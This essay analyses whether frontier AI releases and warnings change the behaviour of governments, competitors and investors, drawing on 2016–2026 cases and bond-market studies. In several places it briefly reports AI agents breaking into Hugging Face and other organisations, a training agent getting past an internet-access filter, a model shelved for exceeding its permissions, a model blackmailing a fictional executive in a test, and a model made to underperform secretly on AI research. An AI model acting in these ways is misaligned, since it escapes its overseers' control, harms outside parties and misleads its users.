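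In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also chaired a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend, and argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), and they ended the hearing without agreeing what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

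The attack therefore led to more proposals for binding rules, and led to them faster, than any planned demonstration had, but it hadn't led to more completed action. Trump signed an order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whereas Congress was holding a hearing 71 days after OpenAI's admission. The comparison isn't quite fair to the accident, because a president can sign an order alone, while Congress needs a majority in each chamber to pass a law. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act.

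### Who has to obey what

The day before Hawley's hearing, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the promises "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the hearing that a company could decide to stop being morally bound. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

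The rules that developers must obey come from US states and the EU, and most are older than the models that frightened officials in 2026. California and New York passed their transparency laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in early 2026. The EU agreed its rules in 2023. The demonstrations and accidents of 2026 have drawn a good deal of attention and concern, but so far they have led to only one voluntary framework and export controls that lasted 18 days.

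### Which responses a model actually caused

A rule that follows a model's release may have nothing to do with it, as with the American research law that followed GPT-3. There is stronger evidence that the release caused the rule if officials named the model when they acted, acted quickly, targeted the same danger, and weren't already about to do the same thing.

The meeting with the banks passes all of these tests. People familiar with it said that Mythos was the reason for it, it took place on the day of the announcement, it was about cyberattacks, and nobody had previously reported plans for a meeting. It is the best evidence in the record that a restricted release can alert a government. But it led only to a warning, from officials who couldn't regulate Anthropic.

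The June order is the next best case. Its text doesn't mention any model, but MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* reported that officials increasingly cited Anthropic's Mythos Preview as evidence that AI was changing the threat. The order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity and gives the Treasury a leading role, which suggests that the policy began with a scare about banks. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* also names GPT-5.5-Cyber, a hacking model that OpenAI announced in May, as a reason for the policy change.

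The export controls are harder to interpret, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Officials might have treated Fable 5 harshly because of this dispute. The request to OpenAI suggests that they were worried about the capability itself, since OpenAI had no such dispute and officials still wanted to hold back GPT-5.6, which they reportedly thought was on par with Mythos. That worry doesn't explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

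The sponsors of the kill switch bill named the attack as a reason and also cited the controls on Mythos and Fable. By July, officials had seen three months of alarming news about AI and hacking, so nobody can say how they would have responded to the attack alone. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that policy windows tend to open as similar experiences accumulate. This accumulation makes the separate effect of any single model very hard to measure.

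Even where a model did cause a response, building it may not have given governments much extra time. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready by late June, about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had never built its model, officials would probably have faced a similar one that summer, though perhaps with a less prominent warning from its developer. In the earlier formula $pg>a$, this makes $g$, how much sooner governments noticed, a matter of weeks. It also limits $a$, because Anthropic can't have sped OpenAI up by much if OpenAI was already that close behind.

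## Are warnings believed when they come from the company selling the model?

The Federal Reserve had to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos Preview could do, and Anthropic stood to gain from being believed. Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which can attract customers and investors or justify rules that burden rivals. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within two weeks both companies had called for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released new flagship models and filed to go public.

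Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) reported that the company's filing listed catastrophic or existential threats to humanity among its risks. This gives investors little evidence of what Anthropic believes, because American law requires a company selling shares to disclose its important risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Anthropic's lawyers might therefore have included extinction even if nobody at the company worried about it.

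### What a believable warning costs

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would not be worth taking for someone who was bluffing. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can infer something about a worker from a degree because weaker students find degrees harder to earn.

Suppose a warning brings a company benefits worth $b$, such as publicity, and costs it $c$. If the company believes the danger is real, it also gains $v$, the value it puts on reducing that danger. A company that believes its own warning will give it if $b+v>c$, while one that doesn't will give it only if $b>c$. Officials can tell the two apart only if

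$$b<c<b+v$$

Words cost almost nothing, so both kinds of company will issue a press release. Say officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is sincere, and that 90 per cent of sincere companies and 60 per cent of insincere ones would issue such a warning. Hearing it should raise their estimate only to 60 per cent. But if 40 per cent of sincere companies would cancel a valuable product over the danger, and only 4 per cent of insincere ones would, a cancellation should raise it to 91 per cent. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

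A costly signal shows that a company believes its warning, but the company could still be wrong. NewsX reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the alarm over Mythos as "BS from self-delusion". To answer him, Anthropic needed outsiders to test the model, because giving up revenue would have shown only that the company was sincere.

Some of the clearest signs that warnings are sincere have come from employees who risked or gave up money when they left. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives both examples. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators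 see AI doom*, wrote that a communications firm had sought interviews for Coxon. This makes his warning look less spontaneous, but it doesn't change what he gave up.

### The charge that it was publicity

Within days of the GPT-2 announcement, researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, was among those who called the decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. She argued that secrecy would hurt students with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

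Jack Clark replied to her on Twitter that OpenAI was worried about people impersonating others and fabricating news. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher whose blog post Zeus News reproduced, thought both were partly right. He found it plausible that the model's fake articles had alarmed the staff. But he also thought OpenAI had a history of using its blog to get press attention for immature work and had probably orchestrated the coverage.

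Lipton's main objection was that GPT-2 was ordinary science, which any of dozens of laboratories might match in a month or two, but the first full-size public copy took six months. Still, OpenAI had no product to lose by withholding GPT-2 and lost mostly goodwill, so by the costly-signal test the decision was weak evidence of sincerity. Cameron's account of colleagues who became worried in private, weeks before any press coverage, is better evidence, though he gave it later and was defending his own project.

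Mythos Preview drew the same charge. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive comparing Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters for $100 million. Altman was selling a rival product, and two months later OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in much the same way, though at the White House's request. Altman also left out that Anthropic was paying part of the cost of the defensive programme, which even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of the company, called "likely a good thing" (*What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

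*Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. She called Anthropic's language "purposely vague" and asked whether the company was trying to attract investment without scrutiny. Anthropic did have a reason to withhold details, because 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired when it announced the model, and describing them would have helped attackers. But a company that was exaggerating could have given the same reason.

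Outsiders could check part of the claim. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. However, the systems Mythos Preview attacked had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The test supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance but didn't show how the model would do against a well-defended bank.

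Martin also observed that organizations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity". This applies to security firms and companies' computer security executives as well as AI developers, so a government that checks Anthropic's warning with those firms or executives may hear from more people who benefit from alarm.

It isn't clear that fear sells AI to ordinary customers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because it suggests that a technology powerful enough to end civilization can also handle everyday tasks like answering email. But he also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he describes are empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show people using AI to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. If fear worked on the public, some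 companies would presumably have used it in these commercials.

Investors may respond differently to such warnings. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram repeats a joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine that Altman got OpenAI valued at $150 billion by saying nobody should let the company build its product.

Companies also have a strong reason to understate danger. In January 2026 Dario Amodei warned that AI companies were themselves a source of risk, and that the amount of money in AI would tempt their leaders to play down its dangers (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). One danger he discussed was that a Claude model had blackmailed a fictional executive during a test, a result Anthropic could have kept private.

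Alexander's main reply to the charge that such warnings are publicity is that Amodei and Altman were worried about AI long before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a written debate about superintelligence in 2013, when he wasn't working in the technology industry. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. This is good evidence that they didn't invent their concern to impress investors. But it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous, and a sincere person can still time and word a warning to suit the company.

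Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He says that over half of the AI researchers in one survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey found between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Financial interests can't explain even the lower figure, since most of the respondents were academics.

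### The charge that it was meant to shape the rules

Regulatory capture means a company gets rules written for its own benefit. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

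Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, Clark had also written that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei published a long statement rejecting "inaccurate claims" about the company. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his investment firm owned part of it, and Sacks was also a venture capitalist.

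The laws Anthropic supported are better evidence of its motives than what either side said about them. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back California's SB 53. Most of that law's duties fall on large developers, including Anthropic, so it is a poor way to hurt startups. Amodei's 2026 proposals fit the charge of self-interest better. Axios quotes him writing that the release of a model that isn't safe enough "should be blocked or reversed". Nobody can take back published weights, so a rule that depended on reversing releases would favour companies that keep their weights private, as Anthropic does, whether or not he intended that.

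Anthropic has also restricted its own product in a way that could have held back competitors. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic at first made Claude Fable 5 perform worse on some AI research without telling users. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the model so that it refused such requests or passed them to a weaker model, and told the user either way. Limiting AI research may well make the world safer, but it also slows down anyone using Claude to build a rival model.

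In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that takes extinction risk as seriously as Anthropic does, accused the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. If the accusation is true, it makes Anthropic's warnings look less sincere. It also counts against the simple version of Sacks's charge, that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals with regulation, though a company might well prefer mild rules to either strict rules or none.

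Legislators can judge a law without deciding what a company's motives are. They can ask whom the law would burden and whether people with nothing to sell want something similar. Yoshua Bengio, for example, asked the Senate in 2023 for stricter rules than Amodei did.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

In 2026 both companies took actions that cost them something.

| What the company did | What it cost | What outsiders could check |
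|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Nothing, and it removed a possible future cost | The old and new policies |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August) | Two weeks of work on its newest models | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | Several weeks of some training | Little beyond Anthropic's account |
| Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September) | Little unless rivals also slow down | Whether the evaluators it promised get access |
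| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its best models (September) | An open-ended delay | The incident that led to it, in part |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Sales of a planned product | That the model didn't come out, but not the tests |

Neither company seems to have published how much money its pauses cost. OpenAI's August pause covered only training to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Two weeks is nearly a fifth of the eleven-week gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, a delay that matters in a close race but isn't crippling.

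The September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI stopped other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

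But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a senator had opened an inquiry, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits. A company that dismissed the risk of extinction might have paused for the same reasons. So the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI feared losing control of its agents again, but much weaker evidence that it believed Altman's warning about humanity losing control of the future.

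Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI the most, because the company had planned to release it to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said OpenAI held the model back because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Customers wouldn't want a model like that either, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it. But the news came out through the Wall Street Journal, and companies don't normally start advertising campaigns that way.

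Anthropic's August pause is the hardest to judge. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning. Its models had broken into other organizations during such tests, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, had ordinary reasons to stop.

Publishing his essay required little sacrifice from Amodei. He asked for outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries, but Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. If Anthropic lets them in and allows them to publish what they find, outsiders will be able to check its later warnings, which is more useful than another essay.

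The February change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did the most damage to the credibility of its warnings. Anthropic had promised in the policy to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if no other company stopped. While that promise stood, a finding that a new model was too dangerous could force Anthropic to stop, so it had a reason not to exaggerate the danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks later.

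Anthropic may still believe in the danger even though it dropped the pledge. In the race models, a developer can fear disaster and still refuse to slow down alone. Pausing at its own expense is therefore good evidence that a developer believes its warnings, but failing to pause is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Many people who share Anthropic's fears have still lost patience with the company. The Center for AI Safety's statement in November said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", and Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* lists several prominent advocates of AI safety among its signatories.

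### Whether early alarms wear out later ones

Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and Marcus described the pattern as "Scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he traced it back to the GPT-2 announcement, which Amodei and Clark co-wrote. But a company that was honestly worried would also warn people, hold the model back, add safeguards and then release it.

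GPT-2 has a reputation as a false alarm partly because of how journalists reported it. Wired's headline called it "too dangerous to make public", whereas OpenAI had called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment that might be wrong. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that researchers were still divided in August 2019 over whether the decision had been a smart precaution or a stunt. There is little sign that GPT-2's reputation made officials ignore later warnings. Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, seven years after GPT-2.

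Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from other fields, and it is mixed. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, who didn't know their local false-alarm rate, and found that the rate didn't predict whether they took shelter. Both studies concern warnings from a public weather service, so neither tests whether people believe warnings from a company with a product to sell.

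In an older experiment, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read arguments about the powers of prosecutors that came from either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger prosecutors, against his own interest. An AI company might gain the same advantage by asking for rules that limit it, but only if its audience thinks the rules would limit it. Sacks thought Anthropic was asking for rules that would help the company.

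No published experiment seems to have compared how officials react to the same AI warning from a company and from an independent body. Polls on trust in AI companies can't answer the question, because someone who distrusts a company may either dismiss its warning or take it as an admission that its products are dangerous. Senator Elizabeth Warren's response to Anthropic in October 2026 was closer to the second reaction. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* reported that she quoted CEO Dario Amodei's own warnings back to him and argued that such risks needed more scrutiny before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

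Warnings that work may also look false afterwards. In June, Marcus pointed out that two months had passed since the panic over Mythos and the world hadn't ended. That would be true whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or companies had used the time to repair the flaws.

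## Did the demonstrations mostly attract competitors and investors?

Companies and investors have usually reacted to landmark AI models faster than governments, and have committed far more money. This supports critics who say demonstrations alert rivals first. But the largest reaction followed ChatGPT, a free product from which rivals learned that millions of people wanted to use a chatbot. They wouldn't have learned this from a private briefing for officials.

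### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in China. That July China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published an AI plan. Its goal, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), was for China to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, points out that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game against AlphaGo.

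According to a Quartz report at the time, two professors who had advised China on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats had influenced the plan's ambitions. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, suggested that AlphaGo had given China its own "Sputnik moment", but it relied on the same two unnamed professors, so its account adds no independent evidence.

AlphaGo probably made an existing policy more ambitious. China had already published a three-year AI plan in May 2016. Officials had probably drafted much of the new plan before Ke Jie lost, because the two months after his loss were very little time to write a plan covering subjects from voice recognition to Arctic robots and military security. According to New America, Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

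China doesn't publish how much it spends on its AI plans, but CNAS (2019) put national and local government spending on them "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". Lee says Chinese venture capitalists answered the government's call and supplied 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. However, the plan came out more than halfway through that year, so investors must have committed much of this money before they could read it.

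DeepMind didn't build AlphaGo to warn anybody, but the episode supports the premise that officials notice a working system. It also shows the risk of hoping they will respond with caution, because China's leaders decided to build more AI.

### How Microsoft came to pay for GPT-3

In 2018 emails made public in a 2026 trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how sharing it would help Microsoft. TechCentral.ie reported that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI a year and a half later.

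Karen Hao's account of what happened in between centres on a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates in April 2019. OpenAI's video-game-playing AI and its robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube had not excited him. The enlarged GPT-2 could do some basic summarizing and sort of answer questions, and his opposition softened.

Other evidence suggests that this demonstration mattered less than the story implies. Hao herself reports that Nadella and Scott already supported a first investment. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes another motive. In June 2019, Scott told Nadella and Gates that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried". He compared Microsoft with Google and complained that Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a language model Google had published in 2018. So Microsoft was under pressure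 from a rival's published research at the same time as OpenAI's private demonstration.

Gates wasn't fully persuaded in 2019 either. At a later dinner, he told OpenAI's leaders that he doubted large language models could work, according to a New York Times account quoted by Digital Scholarship. He said he would remain sceptical until one could do something that required critical thinking, such as passing an advanced school biology test. Five months later, Greg Brockman gave GPT-4 such a test, and it got 59 of the 60 questions right. Gates wrote afterwards that "the whole experience was stunning" and that he had just seen the most important advance since the graphical user interface, according to InsideHook's *Bill Gates Is a Huge Fan of Artificial Intelligence*.

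The two demonstrations allow a rare comparison because Gates, a sceptic, saw both a weak model and a strong one. He was less opposed after seeing the weak model, but it took the strong one to convert him. This supports the idea that a more capable model is more persuasive, although Gates had chosen the test himself and OpenAI knew in advance what would impress him. Officials rarely tell a developer so precisely what would change their minds.

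The size of Microsoft's investments also grew with the models. Quartz (2026) gives the amounts.

| Date | Investment | What Microsoft had recently seen |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | The enlarged GPT-2 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | GPT-3, which it had licensed exclusively in 2020 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | GPT-4 before its release, and ChatGPT |

The first investment, of a billion dollars, paid for OpenAI's next model. The New Yorker, in a passage reprinted by ArtsJournal, wrote that the money allowed OpenAI to create a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, which matches Hao's figure. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. This is the clearest case in the record of a private demonstration helping to produce a stronger model, and the audience was an investor.

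Research that didn't demonstrate a new model also influenced Microsoft's spending. GeekWire reported that a 2021 paper by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard, which argued that AI models needed many more parameters than people had imagined, helped convince Nadella to spend billions more on infrastructure. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Nadella wrote in an email that he feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*

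Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI less than eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, but the press had reported in October 2022, before the release, that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or hurried the signing, but it didn't start the negotiation. A Microsoft planning document from January 2023 projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, and Nadella later told the court that the investments worked out "because we took the risk" (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026)).

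### Who followed GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened paid access in June. Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied how similar models spread. He concluded that a lack of computing power significantly hindered GPT-3's imitators, while open-source tools and publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped them up. Rethink Priorities, which published the study, dates the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It took 23 months before anyone could download an equally good model, Meta's OPT-175B.

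DeepMind waited a year to announce Gopher. By the end of 2021, Google, Baidu, Huawei, Inspur, Naver, AI21 and a partnership between Microsoft and Nvidia had also announced models of GPT-3's scale. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, took this spike as evidence of strong economic incentives to build such models and strong prestige incentives to announce them. A large model advertises its maker, helps it recruit researchers and can be a source of national pride. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the paper, so Anthropic's founders knew by 2022 how competitors had responded to the model they had built at OpenAI.

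According to Hao, researchers responded to GPT-3 more strongly than their bosses did. Jeff Dean, who then headed Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders wouldn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders weren't interested, so its researchers scraped together chips on their own initiative. Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many. By her account, only DeepMind soon gave the approach more resources. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, had already circulated a memo there arguing for large language models, so DeepMind learned about the approach from a new colleague as well as from a publication.

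Google's own papers don't fit all of this. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, which it had trained on 6,144 of its own chips and 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

$$6\times540\times10^{9}\times780\times10^{9}\approx2.5\times10^{24}$$

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations, so training PaLM took about eight times as many. Google's leaders may not have approved everything Dean wanted, but they had allowed a training run of that size before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

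Hao's account is better supported as a claim about budgets. Each of these companies was spending millions, or perhaps tens of millions, of dollars on a model. None had yet reorganized itself around language models, as OpenAI had.

### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In December Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Google announced its rival chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined laboratory launched Gemini in December 2023.

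Meta trained Llama, its first widely used language model, between December 2022 and February 2023, according to Meta's documentation. The company meant to give the weights only to approved researchers and officials, but they leaked within about a week (Björkegren 2025, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

Investors moved just as quickly. By June 2023 Microsoft's share price had risen 30 per cent since ChatGPT's release, and one investor told BusinessLive (2023) that Google had "just got completely leapfrogged". An analyst quoted in the same article thought Microsoft's revenue from features built on OpenAI's models could reach $99 billion by 2027. That autumn Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion in Anthropic, which less than a year earlier had kept Claude off the market partly to avoid setting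 off a race.

These companies learned little from ChatGPT about what was technically possible. OpenAI had built it from a kind of model it already sold to programmers, and Google had its own large chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 and kept from the public. The public's enthusiasm was new, and it meant that a chatbot could threaten Google's search business. That is a much stronger reason for executives to act than another company's test scores.

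Efforts to warn governments therefore shouldn't be blamed for the boom of 2023. Sam Altman argued after ChatGPT's success that gradual releases give policymakers time to adapt, but gradual releases don't require a free chatbot with millions of users. Hao has reported that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, rumours about Anthropic's unreleased model still helped to speed up a rival.

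### DeepSeek and the fall in chip shares

Investors reacted differently to DeepSeek, at first concluding that the AI industry might need less money. In late December 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on its V3 model that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, but few investors seem to have cared. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which was built on V3, along with a free app, which topped Apple's American download chart a week later. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent because investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for its chips. The fall wiped out almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered.

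The cost estimate had been public for a month and the model for a week. As with ChatGPT, a popular app got a reaction that a paper hadn't.

The scare didn't last. Within two weeks, Google's parent company announced that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and equipment, and Amazon announced about $100 billion, both well above the previous year's figures. Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor and promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had already planned in December to release it around then. The episode is good evidence that a surprising model can make a rival want to hurry, but weaker evidence about how much time the rival saves.

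### What bond yields reveal

A one-day fall in one company's share price is hard to interpret because other news may have contributed. To address this, economists use event studies, in which they measure how prices move around many similar events and test whether chance could explain the pattern.

The latest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covers US government bonds on 30 days between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because AI companies' profits don't directly affect them. The yield on a safe bond mainly reflects how investors value future money, while a share price also depends on the profits they expect.

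In a simple model, the yearly yield $r$ on a safe bond, after inflation, is roughly

$$r\approx\rho+\gamma g+\pi$$

Here $\rho$ measures people's impatience, $g$ is the growth they expect in their spending, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra spending loses value to them as they get richer. The last term, $\pi$, is the yearly chance that savings become worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want. People who expect to die soon or become much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. A release that made investors expect explosive growth or extinction should therefore raise yields.

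Yields instead fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the fall lasted about six weeks after a release. Andrews and Farboodi started measuring before each release date because some outsiders use new models before the public does. Yields seemed to start falling before the release date. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. It was smaller and statistically insignificant around the other 13.

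To see whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. With a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result at least this strong arising by chance was 3.9 per cent. With 30 days either side, it was 13.2 per cent. A second method, which moved the whole series of yields forwards or backwards in time, gave 8 and 15 per cent. Only the first of these four results is significant by the usual 5 per cent standard.

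Taken literally, with $\gamma$ at 2, the fall means that the average release either lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless plenty by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi also describe explanations in which AI is good for growth. For example, if AI's gains go mostly to rich people who save a lot, those people will buy more safe bonds and push yields down.

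Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models, adding many open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the 23 open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero. Whether an open model came from a Chinese laboratory made no meaningful difference. He also noted that the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25 per cent. He calls this a puzzle. His own results on share prices were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

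Investors may thus have noticed model releases, but these studies give no evidence that the releases frightened them. In the simple model, closed releases that made extinction seem more likely would have raised yields. All the releases were public, and most were products, so the studies don't show how investors would react if a company showed a model only to officials.

### Mythos Preview and the shrinking lead

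Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, since Anthropic announced it in April 2026 without selling it to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days later, far too soon to have trained it in response. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the hacking model OpenAI announced in May, could have been a reaction, because a company can adapt an existing model in weeks. OpenAI had almost certainly begun GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's announcement too, though it may have hurried to finish it.

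The companies and agencies that repair software responded too. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Anthropic had given Mythos to its partners to find such flaws, so this is some evidence that the restricted release served its stated purpose, though other new models may have found some of the flaws.

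Anthropic's valuation also rose, from $380 billion in February 2026, two months before the announcement, to about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Mythos Preview probably helped, but Anthropic's sales were growing fast and it released several other models that year. Nobody seems to have published a study that separates these effects.

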